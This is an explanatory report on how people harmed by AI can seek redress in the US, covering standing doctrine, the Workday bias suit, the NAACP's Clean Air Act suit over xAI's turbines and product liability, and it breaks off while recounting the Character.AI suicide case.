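# How people harmed by AI can force developers to act: lawsuits, complaint bodies, reporting rights and audits

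## What legal standing is and why people harmed by AI often lack it

Employers, insurers, welfare offices and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or guide decisions about people who did not choose the software and usually cannot inspect it. Those people belong to an affected community, which is a group that bears harm or risk from an AI system, whether or not its members use it. Rejected job applicants are one example, and the neighbours of a data centre are another. To get a response, they have to put pressure on the developer, the company that builds the system, or on the deployer, the organisation that uses it on people. They can sue, complain to an ombudsman (an independent official who investigates free of charge), report an incident to an authority, or take part in an audit of the system. A lawsuit is the most forceful of these, because a judge can order a company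 to pay damages or to change what it does. But to sue, a person needs standing, which is the right to have a court decide their complaint.

Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, did get his case before a judge. He sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools turned him away because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Three years after he filed, a judge ruled that Workday must face the California suit (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

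Another applicant with the same record of rejections might get a polite form email each time, assume that somebody read her CV, and never hear of Workday. To obtain a remedy, she would have to notice the harm, prove its cause, reach someone with the power to decide, obtain an order, and check that the company obeys it. Standing comes up when she tries to reach the decision-maker, but she cannot show it without first noticing the harm and proving its cause.

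### The federal test

Article III of the US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "Cases" and "Controversies". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) gives the standard reading of those words, in three parts:

- The plaintiff must have suffered an "injury in fact". It has to be concrete, it has to affect the plaintiff personally, and it must have happened already or be imminent.
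- The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury. An injury that results from the independent action of some third party outside the case does not count.
- A ruling for the plaintiff must be likely, and not just conceivably able, to put the injury right.

The plaintiff has to establish all three, and the evidence requirements get stricter as the case goes on. General allegations are enough at the start. Later the plaintiff needs sworn statements of specific facts and, at trial, proof.

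In *Lujan*, conservation groups wanted the government to apply the Endangered Species Act to projects that it helped to fund abroad. Two members swore that they had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return to see crocodiles, elephants and leopards. One of them, when asked when she would go back to Sri Lanka, said she didn't know and mentioned the civil war. The Court held that such "some day" intentions did not add up to an imminent injury. It also held that the Act's citizen-suit provision, which let "any person" sue to enforce the Act, did not give them standing. The Court warned that standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish for someone who complains about how the government regulates somebody else, because the result depends on how that other party reacts. People who want a regulator to act against an AI developer are in this position.

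An organisation can sue for its members, but only if at least one of them would have standing to sue alone. A special interest in the subject is not enough, which is why Defenders of Wildlife lost. Under an earlier case, *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), the suit must also fit the organisation's purpose and must not require each member to take part. Because damages usually depend on what each member lost, that last condition pushes associations towards injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop something. Environmental groups have often met the test. Whale conservation groups had standing because whaling would spoil their members' whale watching, and in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) it was enough that members were reasonably afraid to use a polluted river. A group concerned about AI has to find a member whom the system has scored, rejected or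 put at imminent risk, which is hard when the scoring is secret.

### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a dealership in Dublin, California, to buy a Nissan Maxima. The dealer ran a credit check. The report, from TransUnion, one of the three big US credit agencies, carried an alert that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The salesman refused to sell him the car, and his wife had to buy it in her name. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people.

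Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people, including himself. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate, and it lets consumers claim $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving a loss, plus punitive damages. A jury awarded the class more than $60 million, which an appeal court cut to about $40 million. The U.S. Supreme Court undid most of that award by five votes to four in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021).

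Standing depended on whether TransUnion had sent a person's report to anyone else. Both sides agreed that it had sent reports on 1,853 class members to potential creditors during the seven months covered by the class definition. Those people had suffered a harm close to defamation, which courts have long recognised, so they could claim damages. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but nobody had shown that it left the company in that period. The Court compared them to someone insulted in a letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer.

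The 6,332 also argued that TransUnion might have sent the alert out at any moment. The Court accepted that an imminent and substantial risk can support a suit for an injunction, but held that the risk alone is not enough for damages. It gave the example of a driver who gets home safely with a reckless motorist a quarter of a mile behind her, and who has nothing to sue over. The Court also found no evidence that the 6,332 knew about the alerts, and said many of them would have first learned of their alleged injury from the compensation cheque. It left open whether a person who does know, and suffers distress over it, could sue on that ground.

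The Act gave all 8,185 a private right of action, which lets individuals, and not only officials, sue over a breach of a law. A plaintiff in federal court also needs standing. Even when Congress has given someone a right to sue, the court decides for itself whether that person has been hurt. The Court gave the example of a factory in Maine that breaks a federal pollution law. If Congress gave everyone a right of action over the violation, a woman whose land the factory polluted could sue, but a resident of Hawaii whom it had not harmed could not. Conversely, a person with an obvious injury still loses if no law gives her a claim.

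The desk-drawer reasoning applies to many people affected by AI. For example, a company may hold false fraud scores on a million customers. As long as the scores stay inside the company and cause no harm the customers can point to, the customers probably can't claim damages in federal court.

### The case for the limits

The Supreme Court based this test partly on who should enforce the law. The Constitution gives the President the duty to see that the laws are faithfully carried out, and *Lujan* reasons that if Congress could let any citizen sue over any violation, that duty would pass to private litigants and judges. *TransUnion* applies the same reasoning to suits against companies. Officials choose which violations to pursue and answer to voters for those choices, while private plaintiffs and their lawyers are "not accountable to the people". To illustrate the problem, the Court imagined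 a law that gave every American $100 from any business that broke any pollution rule anywhere.

There is also a fairness argument. At the reduced award of about $4,900 per person, some $31 million of TransUnion's $40 million would have gone to people whose reports, as far as the trial showed, no lender ever saw. Similarly, one missing disclosure in a popular chatbot could lead to millions of claims from users who noticed nothing.

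Justice Clarence Thomas, a conservative, dissented, joined by the Court's three liberals. He wrote that TransUnion's conduct was "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress". Justice Elena Kagan objected that the Court was, for the first time, holding that the Constitution barred a specific group of people from suing when Congress had allowed them to. Both remarks appear in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*. *Standing and Privacy Harms*, a critique in Boston University's law review, stresses that a jury had already found the company at fault. *TransUnion, Article III, and Expanding the Judicial Role* (2022), an article for the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, accepts that courts should keep out of the executive's business but argues that defining private rights is a job for Congress.

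The accountability argument seems much stronger for *Lujan* than for *TransUnion*. Anyone could have sued in the wildlife case, but in the credit case Congress had let only consumers sue, and only over errors in their own files. Smaller damages could have met the objection that they would get a windfall.

### Outside the federal courts

Article III binds only federal courts. State courts apply their own standing rules, so a claim that fails in one system may survive in the other. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023), in *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, point to Illinois's biometric data law and California's consumer privacy law as statutes that let people sue in state court over particular harms from computing. State rules can also be strict. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property to sue.

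Other countries have different rules on standing. In England, a person who challenges a public body's decision needs a "sufficient interest", and campaign groups with no injured members have often met that test. European data protection law gives people a right to information about how a company uses their data, even if they have lost nothing by it. Ride-hailing drivers in the Netherlands used this right to sue Uber and Ola, and won disclosure of data about their work and of the logic behind its use.

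### What AI does to each step

The applicant with the form emails fails at the outset because she does not know that software rejected her. Metcalf and colleagues treat this as a basic obstacle for anyone denied a job or a loan by an algorithm. Facebook users likewise did not know that software had kept certain housing adverts from them. The US Department of Justice settled with Meta over this in 2022, and Meta had to build a new system for delivering the adverts, but the users gained no right to sue. New York City's Local Law 144 addresses the problem directly by requiring employers to tell applicants when they use an automated hiring tool and to publish an audit for racial and gender bias. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) observe in *What Comes After Harm?* that employers do not have to fix what the audit finds.

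Even if the applicant does find out, one rejection, or thirty, proves little. This kind of bias shows up when someone compares thousands of outcomes, and the employer and the software company hold those records. Courts are used to asking what happened to one person. Metcalf and colleagues give the example of face recognition that makes more errors on minority faces because of the photographs its developers trained it on. Robert Williams could sue the Detroit police because they wrongly arrested him, but nobody can sue over the training photographs.

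People who ask for the records are often told that these are trade secrets. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI systems, several of which involved this defence. Idaho claimed trade secrecy for the formula that set care budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. In Houston, the same defence initially kept teachers from examining the model that rated them.

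It can also be unclear whom to sue. Workday argued against Mobley that employment discrimination law did not apply to it because it only supplied software and the employers made the decisions. The court rejected this, but nearly every firm can make a similar argument when one company trains a model, another builds a product on it and a third uses the product. Such an argument relies on the part of the federal standing test that excludes injuries caused by third parties. Pi and colleagues found that people tended to get some remedy where they could trace a documented harm to an identifiable institution, and that harms spread over many actors were harder to contest. They picked well-documented disputes, so we cannot tell from their cases how often either happens.

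Some losses are also too small for anyone to pursue alone. A slightly worse insurance quote costs a customer less than a lawyer charges for an hour. Class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim, exist for this reason, but proving a claim for a whole group has its own difficulties.

Few cases get as far as an order. Xiao and colleagues reviewed 1,060 incidents in a public, volunteer-run repository of AI harms. The organisation responsible made some kind of statement in 51 per cent of them. Some remedy followed in 15 per cent, compensation in 6 per cent, and the withdrawal of a product or feature in 4 per cent. These figures are rough because a language model did most of the coding, agreeing with human coders on 87 per cent of the actions, and because the repository relies mainly on press reports, which miss quiet settlements and internal fixes. Even if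 the true share of remedies were double, most incidents would end without one.

Rulings and fines are not always enforced either. Medicaid recipients in Idaho overcame the trade-secret claim by arguing that the state had given them no fair chance to contest cuts to their care, and in 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula. Pi and colleagues report that the state had still not fully complied by 2026. The American face-recognition company Clearview AI has largely avoided paying fines from several European data protection authorities by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

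### Courts as route and roadblock

Metcalf and colleagues call US courts "the primary route—and the primary roadblock" for people seeking redress for algorithmic harm. They name three obstacles: missing documentation, standing and expert evidence. They argue that companies have a reason not to look for dangers in their systems, since a firm can be liable for those it knew about and ignored. Expert evidence is an obstacle because a judge decides beforehand whether an expert may testify. Under the *Daubert* standard of 1993, the judge asks whether others have tested and peer-reviewed the method, what its error rate is and whether the field accepts it. Researchers still disagree about how to measure an algorithm's effects, so a plaintiff's expert can easily fail to meet this standard.

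In *Newman v. Google*, Black video creators alleged that YouTube's software restricted their videos because of race. As evidence, they cited a complaint about biased filtering tools at Google by Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led the company's AI ethics team. The court set this evidence aside because it could not tell whether YouTube used the same tools. Only YouTube could have settled that question, and it had no duty to publish information about its tools.

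The creators lost, though, because the court found too little to show intentional discrimination, no state action that would bring in the First Amendment, and no commercial advertising. Those are failures to meet the terms of particular laws and had little to do with standing. Metcalf and colleagues also overstate the law when they write that discrimination must be intentional to count, because US employment law reaches some practices that fall more heavily on a protected group whatever the employer meant. A rejected applicant who knows what happened has a concrete injury and will usually have standing. The federal test shuts out people with a false score that nobody has yet used, people at risk of a harm that has not yet happened, and people who cannot tell whether the system affected them at all.

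To help people who lack standing to sue a developer, Metcalf and colleagues propose a law that would require developers to submit an assessment of their system's likely effects to a public agency, and would let people affected sue the agency for accepting a poor one. Environmental law in the United States already works this way, and *Lujan* leaves room for it. In a footnote, the Court said that someone living next to the site of a planned dam can challenge the licensing agency for skipping an environmental study, even if the study might change nothing and the dam is years from completion, but someone at the other end of the country cannot. On that reasoning, an applicant about to be screened by an AI tool could probably challenge an agency that had approved a careless assessment of it, while someone with no application pending could not.

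## Environmental citizen suits and the case against xAI's turbines

In the summer of 1978 a contractor sprayed oil containing PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, along about 240 miles of roadside in North Carolina. The state decided to bury the contaminated soil in Warren County, where most people were poor and Black. Residents sued and lost. When the trucks began arriving in September 1982, people marched and lay down in the road. Over about six weeks the police arrested more than 500 of them, and the state filled the landfill despite the protests.

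Histories of the environmental justice movement usually begin with the Warren County protests, because they led others to ask whether the county was typical. In 1983 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found that three of the four off-site hazardous-waste landfills in eight southeastern states were in mostly Black communities. In 1987 the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination, published a national study in which race predicted the location of commercial waste facilities better than income did.

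### How the civil-rights route narrowed

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in any programme that receives federal money, and state environmental agencies receive a lot of it. Federal agencies had also written rules under Title VI against decisions with a discriminatory effect, whatever the motive. Communities near dumps and factories needed those rules because officials rarely leave evidence that they chose a site because of race.

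In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's English-only driving test, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that private people can sue over intentional discrimination but cannot sue to enforce the rules on discriminatory effects. Five days before the decision, on 19 April 2001, a federal judge had barred a new cement plant from operating in a mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhood of Camden, New Jersey, because the state had not considered what the plant would add to the pollution there. An appeal court overturned that order in December because of *Sandoval*.

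People could still complain to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but in 2016 the US Commission on Civil Rights reported that the agency had never made a formal finding of discrimination. In 1994, President Clinton had ordered federal agencies to address the heavier environmental burdens on minority and low-income communities, but his executive order gave nobody a right to sue. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

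### How a citizen suit works

In 1970 Congress created another way to sue. Section 304 of the Clean Air Act allows citizen suits, in which private people or groups enforce a public law against a violator. They can sue a company that breaks an emission standard or builds a major source of pollution without a permit, and they can sue the EPA for failing to perform a mandatory duty. Most major federal environmental laws passed since then have a similar provision.

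Before suing over an emission standard, a plaintiff must write to the company, the state and the EPA, then wait 60 days, which gives the company time to comply and officials time to act. If the EPA or the state has already gone to court over the same violation and is "diligently prosecuting" the case, citizens cannot bring their own. No waiting period applies to a suit over building a major source without a permit.

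A judge can order the company to stop or to install better controls, and can fine it. The maximum fine is $124,426 for each day of violation, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) against the AI company xAI. A single violation that continued for a year could therefore lead to a fine of about $45 million. The money goes to the US Treasury, except that up to $100,000 can pay for projects that benefit public health or the environment, as the U.S. Department of Justice notes in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). The people who breathed the pollution get no money, but their lawyers can ask the judge to make the company pay their legal fees. Without that rule, few groups could afford to bring a case.

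### Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw

The defendant in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) ran a hazardous-waste incinerator in Roebuck, South Carolina. Its permit to release treated water into the North Tyger River limited the amount of mercury, and the company exceeded that limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995.

When Friends of the Earth and a local group gave notice that they would sue Laidlaw, its lawyer asked the state to sue the company first. He drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. On the last day of the notice period, Laidlaw and the state settled for $100,000 and a promise to make "every effort" to comply. The trial judge ruled that this was not diligent prosecution and let the groups' suit proceed.

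The judge also found that the mercury had done no proven harm to the river, so Laidlaw argued that nobody could have standing. The Supreme Court disagreed, by seven votes to two. The federal standing test requires an injury to the plaintiff, not to the environment. Kenneth Lee Curtis lived half a mile from the plant and had fished, camped and swum in the river as a teenager. He said he would like to do so again but was worried about what Laidlaw was putting into it. Other members had given up walking, picnicking or birdwatching along the banks. The Court thought these fears reasonable because nobody disputed that Laidlaw was releasing more mercury than its permit allowed.

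Laidlaw also objected that a fine paid to the Treasury does not help Mr Curtis. The Court answered that a fine discourages the company from polluting his river again. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought this turned a private group into "a self-appointed mini-EPA". The Justice Department used his argument against the neighbours of xAI's turbines.

The permit made the groups' case much easier because it set a numerical limit on mercury. They had to show that Laidlaw's measurements exceeded the limit and that members stayed away from the river because of the discharges. They did not have to prove that the mercury had made anyone ill or that the company had been careless.

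### Do citizen suits reduce pollution?

Citizens have brought most of their environmental suits under the Clean Water Act, largely because companies that discharge into rivers must measure what they release and file public reports. A group can often find violations by reading those reports. Air pollution was harder to check until 1990, when Congress required large sources to hold operating permits and certify their compliance.

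David Adelman and Jori Reilly-Diakun (2021) found in *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top* that citizen suits cluster where environmental groups are already strong. So a poor county with weak regulators may also have nobody to sue on its behalf.

It is hard to measure whether the suits reduce pollution, because groups pick the worst polluters, which officials might have pressured anyway, and many disputes end in a settlement or during the notice period. *Private provision of public goods by environmental groups* (Laura Grant and Christian Langpap, 2019) covers 2,150 American watersheds from 1996 to 2008. Where water groups were active, the water held more oxygen and more of it was fit for fishing and swimming. But such groups also restore streams, test water and lobby, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from lawsuits. An earlier paper by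 Langpap and Jay Shimshack, *Private citizen suits and public enforcement* (2010), found that suits under the Clean Water Act displaced some of what regulators would otherwise have done. The gain from a suit is therefore probably smaller than a count of court victories would suggest.

Fines can also be too low, or come too late, to change much. The trial judge in *Laidlaw* calculated that the company had gained about $1.09 million by not complying and fined it $405,800, reasoning that its legal bills would add to the deterrent. Environment Texas and the Sierra Club sued ExxonMobil in 2010 over illegal releases from its refinery and chemical plants at Baytown, near Houston, using the company's own reports as evidence. They won a fine of $14.25 million, about what Exxon had saved by delaying improvements. The company kept appealing until the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in 2025.

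### The turbines at Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI, which SpaceX now owns, develops the chatbot Grok and runs it from data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. xAI installed gas turbines to power these centres. According to the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, the company had put 35 turbines at its first site, next to the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown, by March 2025, and had started running them without first applying for a permit. Residents held public meetings and wrote hundreds of letters and comments. An xAI subsidiary eventually got a permit for a different set of turbines at the site. The permit limits emissions of nitrogen oxides, which form smog, to 87 tons a year.

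For its second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. On 25 July 2025 an xAI executive, Brent Mayo, told the state's environmental regulator by email that the company believed it could run them there without permits. The regulator agreed four days later, provided that each turbine stayed on a portable unit such as a flatbed trailer and remained on the site for less than a year. The first three arrived on 1 August, and the NAACP alleges that there were 27 by mid-December.

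The NAACP and its Mississippi branch say the regulator had no power to make this exemption. Mississippi's air-quality plan is enforceable in federal court because the EPA has approved it. The plan exempts "mobile sources", but the Clean Air Act uses that term for things like cars, trains and construction equipment. Under the EPA's rules, a turbine is stationary, even on a trailer, unless it propels itself or is meant to be propelled while it works. The plan has no exemption for temporary equipment. The NAACP also points out that xAI laid concrete pads under the turbines and fitted some of them with exhaust stacks about three storeys high. The regulator's own time limit ran out in August 2026 for any of the first turbines still there.

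A company needs the strictest kind of construction permit for any new plant that could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. To get one, it has to model the effect on local air, let the public comment, and use the best available pollution controls. The NAACP estimates that xAI's 27 unpermitted turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year. Mississippi gave xAI's subsidiary a permit for another gas plant on the same land, with 41 turbines, more than twice the generating capacity, and a limit of 423 tons a year. Per megawatt of capacity, that limit is about a tenth of the NAACP's estimate for the unpermitted turbines. Both figures are maximums, and actual emissions may be lower, but they give some idea of how much a permit can reduce pollution for people living nearby.

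The NAACP sent its notice on 13 February 2026 and sued 60 days later, on 14 April. It emphasises race in its account of the case, saying that more than half the people in neighbouring Horn Lake are Black. But its three legal claims all concern permits and emission limits, not discrimination.

Its lawyers described members' injuries much as lawyers had successfully done in *Laidlaw*. A nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines wears earplugs at night and worries about asthma when she waters her plants. A couple who live five and a half miles away use their garden gazebo less, invite fewer relatives, and have talked about leaving a house their family has had for more than 20 years. These members don't have to prove that the turbines have made them ill.

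On 6 May the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case went on, according to *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group representing the NAACP. The plaintiffs said xAI had responded to the suit by adding more turbines. By June there were 57, according to the news site Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In October Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) put the plant's potential emissions of nitrogen oxides at more than 5,000 tons a year, about three times the estimate in the original complaint.

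### The government's case for stopping the suit

On 15 June xAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that the turbines were mobile and that the NAACP had no right to sue. It also said that a sudden loss of power would largely stop Grok from working, as the legal news service MLex reported in *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026). The same day, the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff, which the Clean Air Act entitles it to do, and then to use that position to drop the case.

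The Justice Department's reading of the Act starts from the Supreme Court's view that citizen suits exist to supplement government enforcement. In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Court imagined an EPA chief who agrees not to fine a polluter in return for its compliance with an order. If citizens could then sue for the fine, they would undo the bargain. The Justice Department argues that a decision to do nothing deserves the same respect as a decision to settle. Mississippi also opposes the suit, so both governments with the power to enforce the law here have chosen not to.

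The constitutional argument is stronger. Like *Lujan*, it rests on the President's duty under Article II to carry out the laws, which the Department says includes deciding which violations to leave alone. The Department accepts that Congress can let a worker sue over discrimination or a business sue over a cartel, because those plaintiffs want compensation for their own losses. But the NAACP is asking for fines that go to the Treasury, which looks much more like a prosecution. The Act allows the government to block a citizen suit by bringing its own, but the Department says a President who thinks nobody should sue xAI would then have to sue it himself to stop others from doing so.

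There are good arguments against this. The False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government and keep a share of the money, expressly allows the Justice Department to dismiss their cases. Congress put no such provision in the Clean Air Act. *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes the power the Department wants as an implied version of the express one. The Department also relies on a footnote in *Laidlaw*, which says that a government opposed to a citizen suit can intervene to bring its views to the court's attention. But that presumably leaves the decision to the judge.

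The Department's theory would also make citizen suits weakest when people need them most, when officials are unwilling to act against a favoured company. The suits would survive mainly where the government approved of them but lacked the staff to sue. That was roughly the position in *Laidlaw*, where the government supported the plaintiffs. Stanley Woodward, the Department's third most senior official, said in a press release that responsibility for enforcing federal law belongs to the executive and "not private interest groups". E&E News quoted him in *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights* and also spoke to legal experts, who thought the Department had this backwards.

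The Department supported its national security argument with a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He wrote that Grok is one of only three advanced AI models suitable for critical military work on secret and top-secret networks. He said it had helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours in a recent campaign, and that a shortage of power or computing capacity would severely affect many of the Pentagon's tools. The Department also argued that no judge could review its reasons for wanting the case closed, so under its theory the declaration's accuracy did not matter.

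If Stanley is right, shutting off the turbines overnight could do serious harm, but a judge can take that into account without dismissing the suit. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barceló* (1982), the Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico during training without the water-pollution permit it needed. The Supreme Court held that a judge could let the training continue while the Navy applied for one. A judge in the xAI case could similarly let the turbines keep running while fining the company or setting a deadline for permits and pollution controls.

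### The October rulings

The government asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, to pause the case. xAI supported the request in a brief on 12 October, stating that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", according to *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), on the news site Bot Mutiny. The appeal court refused because the trial judge, Debra Brown, had not yet ruled.

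On 19 October she ruled that the government could join the case, but that no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act allowed it to dismiss a citizen suit on its own. Earthjustice also quotes her as writing that she did not share the government's "serious constitutional doubts". Four days later the government, now a party, filed a claim against the NAACP. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that the government asked her to declare that the suit could not proceed over its objection. She had just refused something close to this, and the claim may be mainly a way to get a ruling the government can appeal.

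On 30 October she rejected xAI's own motion. She held that the Clean Air Act gave the NAACP the right to sue, that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan, and that citizen suits do not violate Article II. She reasoned that people who bring these suits sue in their own name over harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power". Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) takes this quotation from reports by CNBC and TechCrunch. The ruling on mobile sources removes the company's main defence, but she has not decided whether xAI broke the law. In late November that ruling was still the latest entry on Earthjustice's case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

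The plaintiffs could lose on appeal. When the full Fifth Circuit let the ExxonMobil fine stand in 2024, eight of its judges dissented, worried about private groups usurping the President's role. Seven others answered that the Act limits what citizens can do, that Congress wanted them to sue, and that the government had supported the suit against Exxon. In the xAI case, the government opposes the plaintiffs. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that nearly every major federal environmental law contains a citizen-suit provision, so a win for the Justice Department could weaken all of them.

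So far the suit has not stopped the turbines. On 20 October, six months after the NAACP sued, Earthjustice still described the plant's "continued operation", and the plant had roughly doubled in size since the suit was filed. A judge has rejected the state's exemption, and xAI could be fined for each day of violation. The ruling and any fines might matter less to xAI than the months of computing it has already had.

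### What carries over to AI models

If the NAACP wins, xAI will have to change how it generates electricity, but the case does not concern what Grok does. Neighbours of a data centre can use environmental law because a data centre pollutes like a factory, but rejected job applicants and people with false fraud scores have no equivalent law.

Before people harmed by AI could bring similar suits, legislators would need to set limits that outsiders can check. New York City's audit law for hiring tools sets no minimum score, so an applicant has no violation to sue over, however bad the audit results are. The European Union's AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems, and experts could argue for years about what that means. A law more like the mercury limit might forbid a welfare office from using fraud-detection software that wrongly flags more than, say, one claimant in 200,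 prescribe how to measure this, and require the office to publish the results every quarter. A claimant could then sue using the office's own figures.

Setting a numerical limit for an AI system would be hard. Its error rate depends on whom the deployer uses it on and who checks the results, whereas a ton of nitrogen oxides is the same in Memphis or Houston. A developer could also tune its system to the official test. And a permit protects the company that holds it. Southaven's residents cannot bring a citizen suit over the 423 tons a year that Mississippi has allowed, however bad the air already is, and people harmed by a licensed AI system that stayed within a generous limit would be in the same position.

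Legislators would also have to decide who gets the money. If fines went to the Treasury, the law would face the Article II argument that the government is now making in support of xAI. If the money went to each affected person, that argument would mostly not apply, but *TransUnion* would prevent many people whose bad scores stayed in a company's files from collecting in federal court. An injunction would avoid both problems for people whom the system will soon score again, provided they know about the scoring.

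## Product liability, from cars to chatbots

The neighbours of xAI's turbines can sue because a law limits what a power plant may emit. No law sets a comparable limit for chatbots, but someone injured by one may still be able to sue under product liability law. It lets people sue the maker of a defective product that hurt them, and a jury decides afterwards whether the product was safe enough. One AI developer has settled with bereaved families who sued on this basis, and 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also rely on it.

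### How injured people gained a claim against the maker

For most of the nineteenth century, a manufacturer owed a duty of care only to people with whom it had a contract. In the English case *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a mail coach collapsed and injured its driver. The man who had agreed to keep the coach in repair escaped liability because his contract was with the Postmaster General, not the driver. When factories began selling through dealers, this rule protected nearly all of them, since the customer's contract was with the dealer.

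Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer in New York State. While he was driving, the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and he was thrown out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it, though a reasonable inspection would have exposed the weak wood. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court upheld his claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that a badly made car is certain to endanger people, and that Buick knew people other than the dealer would ride in it and therefore owed them a duty of care.

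MacPherson still had to prove that Buick had been careless, but William Greenman did not have to prove that about the maker of his power tool. He was using a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe that his wife had given him, when the piece of wood he was shaping flew out and hit him on the forehead. His experts blamed weak screws. The manufacturer argued that he had waited too long to complain under its warranty. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court held that the terms of the warranty did not matter. A company that sells a product, knowing that buyers will not inspect it for defects, is liable if a defect injures someone. Justice Roger Traynor wrote that the aim was to make manufacturers bear the cost of injuries instead of the injured people, who cannot protect themselves.

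This is strict liability, which requires no proof that the maker was careless. Most states adopted it over the following years. Florida did so in 1976 and extended it to bystanders whom the maker could foresee, so a person may have a claim over a product she never bought or used.

### What makes a product defective

Courts recognise three kinds of defect. In a manufacturing defect, one copy is made wrong, like a car with a bad wheel. A design defect is present in every copy because the design itself was unsafe. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger they could have avoided had they known. The chatbot cases mostly allege design and warning defects.

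Many courts use the risk-utility test to decide whether a design is defective. Under this test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have prevented expected harm greater than the burden of adopting it, which includes both money and any usefulness the product would lose. If the alternative would prevent *N* injuries a year, each causing harm worth *L*, and its yearly burden is *B*, the existing design is defective when *B* is less than *N* × *L*.

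Suppose a chatbot has no crisis cut-off, a feature that ends a conversation when a user seems suicidal and connects them to a helpline. All figures in this table are invented.

| Effect of adding the cut-off | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Prevents 6 deaths, at $10 million each | $60 million saved |
| Costs money to build and run | $8 million |
| Ends 2 million harmless conversations by mistake, at $5 each | $10 million |
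| Leads to 1 death by leaving a user alone in a crisis | $10 million |
| Total cost of the cut-off | $28 million |

On these figures the cut-off prevents $60 million of harm at a cost of $28 million, so the chatbot is defective without it. If the cut-off prevented only two deaths, it would prevent $20 million of harm and the developer would win. The verdict therefore depends on how many deaths a cut-off would prevent, and the best evidence for that is in the developer's logs. A plaintiff can demand those logs if the suit survives the first attempt to dismiss it. The chatbot's general benefits do not help the developer unless the cut-off would reduce them, so the developer cannot defend the lack of a cut-off by pointing to the millions of people who use the chatbot for homework.

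Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and states differ on the test. Florida's highest court held in 2015 that a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and that the plaintiff does not have to show an alternative design. California allows either that test or a weighing of risks and benefits. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps the families suing OpenAI, because most of them sued in California.

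A court that asks whether a design was reasonable comes close to asking whether the designers were careless, even though lawyers call this strict liability. But the plaintiff still does not have to prove what anyone at the company knew or did.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using it in April 2023, when app stores rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became withdrawn, left his basketball team and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. A therapist who did not know about the app attributed his problems to social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages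 with that character.

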